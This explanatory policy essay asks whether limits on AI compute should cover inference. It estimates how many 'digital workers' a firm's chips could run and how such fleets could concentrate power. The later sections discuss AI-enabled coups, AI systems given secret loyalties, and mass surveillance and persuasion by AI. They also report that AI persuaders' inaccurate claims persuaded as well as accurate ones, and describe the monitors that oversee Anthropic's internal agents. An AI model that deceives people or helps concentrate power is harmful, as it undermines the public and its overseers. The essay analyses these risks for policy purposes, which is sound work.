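# Should Limits on AI Compute Cover Inference? Automated Labor and Concentrated Power

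## Training, inference and two ways to limit concentration

In AI policy, compute means computing power and the specialised chips that supply it. Governments have regulated AI partly through compute since the early 2020s, because chips are easier to find and count than data, algorithms or finished models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues give four reasons why compute is suited to regulation in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large AI projects need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can deny someone chips, whereas data and models are easy to copy. Chip performance is easy to measure. A few companies dominate several steps of chip production.

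Most of the resulting rules count the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it. This gap matters for concentrated power because a company or government with a capable model can put many copies to work at once, and the number of copies depends on how much compute it has to run them.

### Making a model and running it

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that turn an input into an output. To train it, the developer repeatedly feeds data through the network (a forward pass), measures how far the output is from the desired one, and works back through the network to adjust the weights (a backward pass). For many language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) approximate the total number of arithmetic operations in training as 6 × P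 × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. It uses only forward passes and doesn't change the weights. Because the weights are a file, a developer can load them onto as many chips as it has, so one training run can supply any number of copies. An instance is one running copy of a model working on one task or conversation, though one group of chips usually handles many instances at once. An actor's inference fleet is all the instances it can run at once, together with the chips that run them. Sastry and colleagues describe the compute needed for deployment as essentially a product of the model's size and design and the number of instances.

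Part of a fleet usually serves outside customers. Served inference is inference that a developer or cloud firm runs on those customers' instructions. Internal use is inference that a developer directs for its own purposes, such as research. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because they can run on identical chips and weights.

The same chips can often do both training and inference, because both consist largely of the same kind of arithmetic. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman describe the graphics processor as a general-purpose chip that has become dominant for training, and note that application-specific chips could help with deployment at scale. The overlap is imperfect because a large training run ties thousands of chips together on a single job, while inference can be split into separate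 jobs for smaller groups of chips. Still, a firm that finishes a training run on general-purpose chips does not have to buy new hardware to use the result. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, based partly on an older Amazon estimate of 90% for its cloud business. Their judgement included search, translation and voice recognition, so it is weak evidence about how frontier developers divide their chips today.

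Two similar-looking units cause a good deal of confusion here. FLOP counts floating-point operations, and so measures an amount of computation. FLOP/s measures speed. The European Commission connects them in its formula for training compute:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the average fraction of that peak the chips achieve. For Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Analysts often express the computing capacity of other chips in H100-equivalents (H100e).

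A developer running 10,000 H100s at half their peak speed could perform 10^25 FLOP of training in about 23 days. If the same chips then ran the finished model for a year at the same utilisation, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly sixteen times as much. A rule that counts only training FLOP would not cover that year of use.

### Thresholds, caps and three horizontal limits

A training threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties, such as testing the model and notifying a regulator. A developer may cross the threshold if it fulfills those duties. A cap is a limit that a developer may not legally exceed.

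The compute figures in EU and US frontier-AI rules are thresholds. Caps are rarer, though the United States came close to imposing one on other countries in early 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a Biden administration export rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Each country in the middle tier, which contained most of the world, could have imported only 50,000 advanced chips a year unless the buyers met fairly onerous security requirements. The limit would have applied whether buyers meant to train models or run them. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May 2025.

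A horizontal limit on concentration restricts how much of one layer of the industry a single actor may have. There are three main versions for compute.

| Horizontal limit | What it counts | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap on a single run | FLOP that go into one model | Further training runs; all inference |
| Training cap on an actor | FLOP that go into all of the actor's models over a period | All inference |
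| Compute share cap | Chips the actor owns or uses, as a fraction of all AI compute | How the actor divides its chips between training and inference |

Suppose a firm holds 200,000 H100e and runs them at half of peak speed. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP per training run, it would reach the cap in about twelve days and could then start another run. If lawmakers also capped the firm's total training at 3 × 10^26 FLOP per year, it would have to stop training after about 35 days. It could then use all its chips for inference for the other 330 days. A stricter training cap can therefore increase the number of AI workers a firm runs, because it leaves more chip time for inference.

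A compute share cap does limit the whole fleet. If it forced this firm down to 100,000 H100e, the firm could do half as much of everything. The cap would cover inference unless lawmakers wrote an exemption. It is also blunt, because it treats a chip used to answer a hospital's questions the same as a chip used to develop the owner's next model. To restrict the running of models directly, lawmakers would need an inference cap, a ceiling on the compute used to run models, which they could set per output, per system or per actor.

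### Structural separation and the four layers

The other way to limit concentration sets no quantity at all. It restricts which parts of the industry one firm may combine. Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers:

- **Chips.** Nvidia designs most of the graphics processors for AI (between 80 and 95%, on the estimates they collected), and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them.
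- **Cloud.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the business of housing chips in data centres and renting out their capacity.
- **Models.** Developers gather data, train models, and either let others download them or give access through a programming interface.
- **Applications.** These are the products that people use directly.

Their example is a user who asks ChatGPT for a joke. ChatGPT, the application, uses an OpenAI model. That model runs on Microsoft's cloud, which depends on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

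Structural separation forbids one firm from operating in two layers. Separating cloud from models, for instance, would directly affect Google, which rents out data-centre capacity and also develops frontier models. The idea comes from the law of networks, platforms and utilities, which has long governed industries that tend towards monopoly. That law also includes price controls and duties to serve all customers on equal terms. Narechania and Sitaraman favour such rules over reliance on antitrust suits, because courts can take years over a case and then address only the conduct at issue. They worry that the owner of a scarce lower layer will favour its own products in higher layers, and that a few firms will gain outsized political influence along with their wealth.

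Inference depends on every layer, since someone must supply the chips, host them, provide the weights and decide what the instances do. Separation changes who controls each of these, but it may not reduce the number of instances that any one actor can command, because a model developer without a cloud business can still rent chips from a cloud provider.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

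The EU's AI Act has the most developed threshold. It places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model with high-impact capabilities falls in this class, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as amended to 27 July 2026, still has that figure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. Providers of models in the class must evaluate them, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Commission has had the power to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

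The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, with tens of models about to cross the threshold, but that it had made no commitment. A higher threshold would cover fewer models, but it would still be based on training compute.

The EU count includes some inference, but only as part of training. The European Commission asks developers to include the compute they use to generate private synthetic data, meaning training material that a model writes. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes model evaluations, exploratory research that contributes only through what people learn from it, and the ordinary work a model does after deployment.

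Under EU law, providers of systemic-risk models must keep assessing and mitigating risks after training ends, for as long as the model is in use. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, and can consider how widely the model is used when it does so. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* lists the number of business and end users among the criteria, along with the model's autonomy and scalability. Annex XIII of the Act, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, presumes a high impact on the EU market once a developer has made a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has proposed a way to measure this "reach", in view of risks such as bias that matter when many people use a model. These tests measure how many users a model has, and a developer running three million instances on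 its own projects might have no registered users for that work.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as Caputo recounts. The order also had a reporting rule for large computing clusters, which came closer to addressing inference than anything else in either jurisdiction. Owners had to report any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A capacity rule applies to chips whether they are used for training or inference, but the drafters were concerned with clusters that could host very large training runs, and the rule required only a report.

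Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging non-statutory code, and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. The main federal bills pending in Washington would not change this much:

- The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.
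- The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
- Anthropic's draft federal bill builds on a framework that covers a developer only if its models are very large and it also has annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, as summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

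Revenue is a rough stand-in for served inference, since a developer that answers more requests usually earns more. But internal use brings in no revenue directly. Anthropic's research-spending test might cover some internal use, but only for developers that already train very large models.

None of these proposals is law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found the shape of the party's AI agenda unclear. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects pressure for frontier-model rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

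### A firm that obeys every training limit

Suppose a developer has followed all these rules. It notified the Commission before starting its large training run, tested the model and secured the weights, and it reports serious incidents. Suppose it is also subject to a training cap, which it has never exceeded.

The developer now runs five million instances. Two million answer customers, and the other three million work for the firm itself, writing its software, running experiments for its next model, drafting its submissions to regulators and arguing its case to voters. A year later, it has bought more chips and doubled the number of instances. It must still assess its model's risks, but the increase triggers no new duties and brings the firm no closer to any legal limit. Should the law limit inference, and if so, in what unit and for which actors?

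## Estimating how much work a fleet can do

Five million instances may do more or less work than five million employees. An instance can work through the night and write faster than a person can think, but it may need far more words to finish the same job. To compare the two, the research organisation Epoch AI uses a unit called the digital worker, which is enough model output to match one person's working day on tasks the model can already do.

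Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, made the estimate for OpenAI in October 2025, using its GPT-5 model. They call the calculation speculative, and their answer comes with a very wide margin of error. The method is simple, though, and anyone can repeat it for another firm:

1. Count the chips that run models, in H100e.
2. Apply the European Commission's formula (chips × time × peak speed × utilisation) to one day. The result is usable FLOP per day.
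3. Divide by the FLOP the model needs to produce one token. The result is tokens per day.
4. Estimate how many of the model's tokens match one person's working day.
5. Divide tokens per day by tokens per working day. The result is digital workers.

### From chips to tokens

Denain and colleagues used press reports to estimate OpenAI's total compute at about 1.1 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 44% of it ran models for users, which gives 480,000 H100e for step 1.

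An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. This is twice the speed the European Commission uses for training, because inference can often use less precise numbers. At that speed, 480,000 H100s would perform 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a day. Real inference is much slower. Denain and colleagues assume that chips achieve between 5% and 30% of their peak, based partly on their estimates for two other models. They arrive at about 10^25 FLOP per day, or about 12% of the H100 peak.

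Utilisation is so low largely because chips wait for memory. To produce a token, a chip must read the model's weights from memory, and it can often do the arithmetic faster than the weights arrive. Epoch AI's separate model of serving costs assumes that each step takes as long as the slower of computation and memory access. Operators reduce the waiting by processing many conversations together, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them.

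For step 3, a model needs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. (The 6 in the Commission's training formula is these 2 plus 4 for the backward pass.) Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. Many large models use only part of their network at a time. Denain and colleagues guess that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. On these figures, OpenAI could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

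Denain and colleagues also estimated the same quantity from usage. If earlier growth had continued, ChatGPT users were sending about 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. At 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day, and business customers who connect to the model directly might add another quarter, bringing the total to 20 trillion. They combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day, so the size of the estimate is at least plausible.

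Later cost figures provide another check on the figure of 19 trillion tokens a day. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief put the company's inference costs at under $1 per million tokens (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, half of it on research and development, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That leaves about $8 billion for inference, which at $1 per million tokens would pay for about 22 trillion tokens a day. This is an average over a year of rapid growth, and the true cost per token was lower by an unknown amount, so the close match is partly luck. Still, a total ten times lower would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

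### From tokens to workers

Step 4 is the difficult one. Denain and colleagues first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers.

That division treats one GPT-5 token as equal to one token of human thought. The other approach uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the same tasks take skilled people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

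Denain and colleagues combine both approaches and reach a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

The METR figures seem the better guide for most purposes, since they are based on the tokens a model used for work that people also did. But they come only from software tasks, and the number of tokens needed to match a given amount of human work varies with the job. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. An estimate for a fleet of translators should therefore use a smaller divisor than one for a fleet of programmers.

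*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimates the same quantity differently. It assumes that a leading agent writes 100 tokens per second throughout an eight-hour workday, or 2.9 million tokens. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often using tools such as a web browser.) Dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens by this gives 6.6 million workers, close to Epoch's median. But this method assumes that an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's. The post also estimates the entire world's AI workforce at only 6.8 million in early 2026. One reason for the low figure may be that the post starts partly from what customers pay for AI, while Denain and colleagues start from what the chips can produce.

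### Which assumption matters most

The table varies one assumption at a time, starting from 480,000 H100e at 12% of peak speed, 530 billion FLOP per token and 2.7 million tokens per working day. These values reproduce the median of 7 million.

| Assumption | Range in Epoch's estimate | Digital workers | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for inference | 350,000 to 620,000 H100e | 5 to 9 million | 1.8 |
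| Fraction of peak speed achieved | 5% to 30% | 3 to 17 million | 6 |
| FLOP per token | 600 billion to 100 billion | 6 to 37 million | 6 |
| Tokens per working day | 8 million to 240,000 | 2.4 to 79 million | 33 |

The chip count matters least, although it is the figure outsiders can estimate best. A regulator with access to a firm's records could read off the tokens per day and skip the first three rows, but the largest uncertainty would still be the value of those tokens.

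Comparisons between firms are more reliable. If two developers run similar models on similar chips, and one has three times as many chips, it can run about three times as many digital workers, however many tokens per day each worker needs. This relative figure may be more useful than the absolute one for judging concentration.

Dividing 7 million workers by 480,000 H100e gives about 15 digital workers per H100e. This ratio is as uncertain as the estimate behind it, and it applies to GPT-5 on the chips OpenAI had in 2025.

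### The estimate from the human brain

An older method, which doesn't use tokens, divides the fleet's computing power by that of a human brain, often put at 10^15 FLOP/s. By this method, OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP per day would have been equal to about 100,000 workers, some 70 times fewer than 7 million.

Part of the gap comes from working hours. The calculation assumes each brain runs 24 hours a day, but a digital worker only has to match an eight-hour workday. Counting only eight hours of brain activity raises the estimate to about 350,000 and cuts the gap to a factor of 20.

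The rest of the gap exists because GPT-5 seems to need far fewer operations than a brain for the work it can do. On the assumed figures, a brain performs about 3 × 10^19 operations in eight hours. GPT-5 would need between 8 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^18 to produce its 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which is 6 to 360 times fewer.

The token method is better for current models because it is based on tasks they have done, and nobody knows the brain's FLOP/s with any precision. The brain figure might still be a sensible low estimate for future models that could do everything an employee does, if those models need far more computation per token.

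### OpenAI's fleet since 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch worked out how many chips that could power. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100e, so a fleet of only GB200s would come to 2.3 million H100e. OpenAI had a mixture of generations, so its total would fall between those two figures. A separate calculation from its cloud spending gave 1.64 million.

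The new figure is compatible with the October figure of 1.1 million. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and steady growth from there to 1.74 million would have given it about 1.2 million in early October 2025.

OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. Half of its 1.74 million H100e is 870,000, which at 15 digital workers each gives about 13 million workers. Epoch has not published this figure, which is calculated from the October estimate with everything else held equal. If OpenAI had moved every chip to inference, the same calculation would give about 25 million.

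The same ratio also gives the compute needed for a given amount of work. Five million instances that each write 100 tokens per second around the clock would produce 43 trillion tokens a day, as much as 16 million digital workers. Running them would take about 1.1 million H100e, a little under two-thirds of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

The fleet has grown a lot since then. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple over the year. With the same even split, tripling would provide 2.6 million H100e for inference, enough for about 38 million digital workers.

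Larger numbers in the news often refer to capacity that does not exist yet. The 10 gigawatts in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) is capacity that OpenAI has signed contracts for, and only running chips can do work. The split between training and inference may also be shifting. OpenAI has announced plans to use 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity and 2 gigawatts of training capacity on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. The inference capacity alone would draw more power than the company's whole fleet did at the end of 2025.

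### Memory, newer chips and cheaper models

Scaling by H100e probably understates the growth, because H100e measures arithmetic, and agents depend heavily on memory. While an agent works, the chips must keep its context (the instructions, files and earlier steps of the task) in fast memory. Each agent has its own context, so a chip can run out of memory before it uses all its arithmetic capacity. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

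The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that Epoch compared chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch modelled agents with a stored context of 262,000 tokens that process about 1,000 new tokens per request. On this workload, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, can do the work of eight H200s, although it counts as only about 2.5 H100e and an H200 as one. The model may be optimistic, because a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput when Epoch checked the model against a real system.

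A newer benchmark, described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), replays recorded coding sessions and directly counts how many agents a system can serve at once while meeting set speed targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 served 57.5 agents and an H200 served 1.4 with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

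An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, compared with an employee's 40. Adjusted for those hours, the benchmark gives about 6 full-time workers per H100e on the older chip and about 95 on the newer one. The ratio of 15 lies between these figures. The gap between the chips is much wider than the eightfold difference in Epoch's model, possibly because the older chip can barely meet the speed targets. An estimator who knows which chips a firm has should use that information, since one fleet can support several times as many agents as another with the same H100e total.

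Epoch's latest worldwide estimate is in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). Li and Bye used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many GB300-equivalents manufacturers could build, then multiplied by the number of agents each could run. With the most capable models, these agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which could work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

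Choosing a cheaper model therefore multiplies the digital workforce by a factor of 11 to 57 without adding chips. The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023, according to a September 2026 report by Emberson and Roodman that Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page summarises. Some of that fall reflects better chips, and some may reflect thinner profit margins. But to the extent that it comes from more efficient models, a firm with a fixed number of chips gains digital workers every year. Longer reasoning reduces the number of workers those chips can run, because each answer takes more tokens.

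Raw token counts have become less informative. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, come from text the agent has already processed. Rereading stored text takes much less compute than processing it for the first time. An analyst who divided a firm's total tokens by 2.7 million would therefore count far too many workers if the total included this rereading.

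### What the number leaves out

Thirteen million digital workers can do only what their model can do, so they could not replace thirteen million employees. Epoch AI tested frontier models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. Its *AI adoption and use* page summarises this work, from October 2026, as showing that the models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. A firm could therefore have far more labour than it needs for some tasks and none for others. Li and Bye also leave open whether there will be enough demand for all the agents the hardware could run.

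Failed attempts reduce the count further. If a model succeeds at half its attempts, a firm needs two attempts on average for each finished task, so its 13 million workers do the work of 6.5 million. The firm also has to detect the failures. Automated tests can do this for much software, but a legal argument or a business plan may need a human reviewer, in which case the number of competent reviewers limits the useful size of the fleet.

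The number also doesn't reflect speed, which Denain and colleagues acknowledge leaving out. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company runs a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. The forecast depends on large future gains in efficiency, but companies can already choose between running more copies and running faster ones. A million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking in total as 50 million at human speed. The faster copies would be much more useful for work in which each step depends on the one before, such as tracing a fault through a program, though the two fleets would do equally well at reading separate documents.

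Finally, customers are already using most of this capacity. The inference half of OpenAI's compute serves about a billion people. To direct all 13 million digital workers itself, the company would have to turn its customers away and give up the revenue that pays for the chips. If it reserved a tenth of the capacity for internal use, it would have 1.3 million digital workers.

Epoch's even split does not show how large that internal share is. The inference half is the compute that serves OpenAI's products, so agents that write code or run experiments for OpenAI's own researchers presumably run on the research half. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. The chips it uses for this may enlarge OpenAI's fleet by as much as a quarter, but OpenAI may be unable to redirect them. An estimate of the labour OpenAI itself commands would have to include the agents in the research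 half and exclude most of those that serve customers.

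## How many instances become power over work, opinion and research

If OpenAI had reserved a tenth of its inference capacity for itself at the end of 2025, it would have had about 1.3 million digital workers. How much power that gives a company depends on what the workers do. Extra copies of a model help a great deal when a job splits into thousands of separate pieces, but much less when it has to wait for something the copies cannot supply, such as a reviewer's approval, a voter's attention or the result of an experiment.

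An owner who wanted more power could use a fleet of AI instances to replace staff who might disobey, to change public opinion, or to speed up AI research and widen a lead over rivals.

### Replacing people who can refuse

Rulers need other people to carry out their plans. Someone who wants to steal an election needs officials to change the count, police to clear the streets and soldiers who will not intervene. Any of these people may refuse, leak the plan or do the job badly. Executives also depend on their staff, who can resign or strike. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this need for cooperation has been an important check on seizures of power, and that AI could remove it by doing the work of officials and soldiers.

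*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that any large undertaking now depends on the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever runs such an organisation has to convince the staff that the work is at least acceptable. With an AI workforce, they could skip that step. 80,000 Hours also expects citizens to lose leverage over the state. Governments have a financial reason to look after people who work and pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue instead, that reason would weaken, and a general strike would cost the government little.

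This argument depends on how many people a plan still requires. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, independently of the others. The chance of exposure is about 99% with 500 participants, about 40% with 50, and just under 10% with ten. The real difference may be larger, because a leader can find ten loyal people more easily than 500.

More instances help the leader only as long as they replace people who could object. Once a fleet can do all of a ministry's paperwork, doubling it doesn't remove anyone else. The fleet needn't be very large. At 15 digital workers per H100e, replacing 50,000 office staff would take about 3,300 H100e. At the pessimistic end of Epoch AI's range, it would take 60,000 H100e, an eighth of what OpenAI used for inference in autumn 2025. A cap that only stopped the largest developers from growing would therefore leave many governments with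 enough chips to replace their officials, if the models could do the jobs.

That is a big condition, given how often current models fail at open-ended work. Much of a ruler's power also depends on physical control, such as holding streets, which instances in a data centre can't provide. The military version of the argument depends on armies deploying autonomous weapons and on someone gaining control of them. 80,000 Hours describes three ways someone could gain that control: a government trains the systems to obey one leader instead of the law, a developer gives them secret loyalties, or an attacker hacks them. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but where coups have succeeded, a few battalions have sometimes been enough because they persuaded other forces not to intervene.

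AI models could still refuse some orders if developers trained them to follow the law, as 80,000 Hours suggests. Soldiers decide individually whether to obey, and a general can replace those who object. Copies of one model share the same weights, so most of them will respond to the same order in the same way, and whoever trains the model largely determines that response in advance. Depending on the training, the copies could be a stronger check than a human workforce or no check at all.

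Anthropic's internal operations show what supervising an AI workforce looks like today. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

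Anthropic still relies on human judgement, since its employees direct these agents and use what they produce. But people see very few of the agents' individual actions, so they have few chances to notice something troubling. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. That would restore some of the scrutiny that a large staff provides unintentionally.

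Power may stay spread out anyway, for two reasons. Most people who hold power today, including voters and the press, stand to lose from a takeover and would resist one they could see coming. A leader who doubts that the AI systems are loyal may also not dare to rely on them. 80,000 Hours takes both points seriously but still considers the risk very concerning. The point about resistance seems weaker the faster AI replaces people, since laws and elections take time.

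### More output, fewer results

This assumes that instances can turn labour into results. In software, one of the fields where agents are most useful, the evidence is mixed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, offers one explanation. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the speed of the whole job rises by this factor:

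speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

A rise of 180% corresponds to coding 2.8 times as fast. If coding had taken about 36% of the time needed for a release, this speedup would raise the number of releases by 30%. Even an unlimited number of instances writing code instantly could then raise releases by only 56%, because testing, reviewing and deciding would take as long as before. Other explanations fit the same figures; for example, some of the extra code may have been worth little.

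Anthropic has run into this limit itself, with human code review becoming the new bottleneck at the company, according to the technology site The Decoder. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* recounts the company's own examples of processes that can't be sped up at all: more intelligence cannot show what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward.

Anthropic considers it possible that companies of 100 people will do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain requires speeding up at least 99% of the work, and a thousandfold gain requires 99.9%. Such companies would therefore have to automate nearly all their reviewing and decision-making as well as their coding, which would remove most of the people who might refuse to carry out instructions.

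An owner can also remove a human bottleneck by accepting more mistakes. A company that ships faulty software loses customers, so it has a reason to keep its reviewers, but a secret police force may not care if it wrongly flags one citizen in a hundred. Surveillance also splits easily into separate jobs. To read 10,000 tokens a day of messages from each of 50 million people, a government would process 500 billion tokens a day. That is under 3% of the tokens OpenAI could produce daily in autumn 2025, on Epoch AI's estimate, and models use less compute to read text than to write it.

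States that once needed many informers and clerks to watch people could do it with a small staff, and the number of people they could watch would grow roughly in proportion to the number of instances. The modest gains in software releases are therefore a poor guide to how much a fleet of instances could help a repressive government.

### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four preregistered experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 online participants and 18,978 conversations.

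In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told whether it was a person or an AI. Afterwards they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect as how much more agreement shifted than in that group.

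The humans had good reason to try hard, because the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours on research. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour training sessions. There they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

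| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after training | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average of 13.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

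The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did exactly as well as the trained debaters, with a margin of error of under two points. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at the slower pace. Across the groups, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

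Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had in fact made up.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after they talked with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The stakes were very low, so the result may not carry over to large donations or votes.

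A persuasion campaign needs little compute. Six replies of 294 words each come to about 2,300 tokens. Allowing 10,000 tokens per conversation to cover hidden reasoning and rereading, a campaign could talk to 50 million voters using 500 billion tokens. On Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI could have produced that many in about 40 minutes in autumn 2025. Human canvassers would need almost 12 million hours for the same conversations, or nearly 6,000 years of full-time work. Any cap high enough to let a company run an ordinary chatbot business would also permit this campaign.

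### Access, attention and rivals

A campaign cannot produce an audience with more chips. The participants in these experiments were paid for their attention, and few voters will volunteer for a 14-minute argument about policy with a stranger. Platforms may also block automated accounts or require users to prove who they are. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in digital media, the number of people a message reaches tends to vary far more than its power to persuade each of them.

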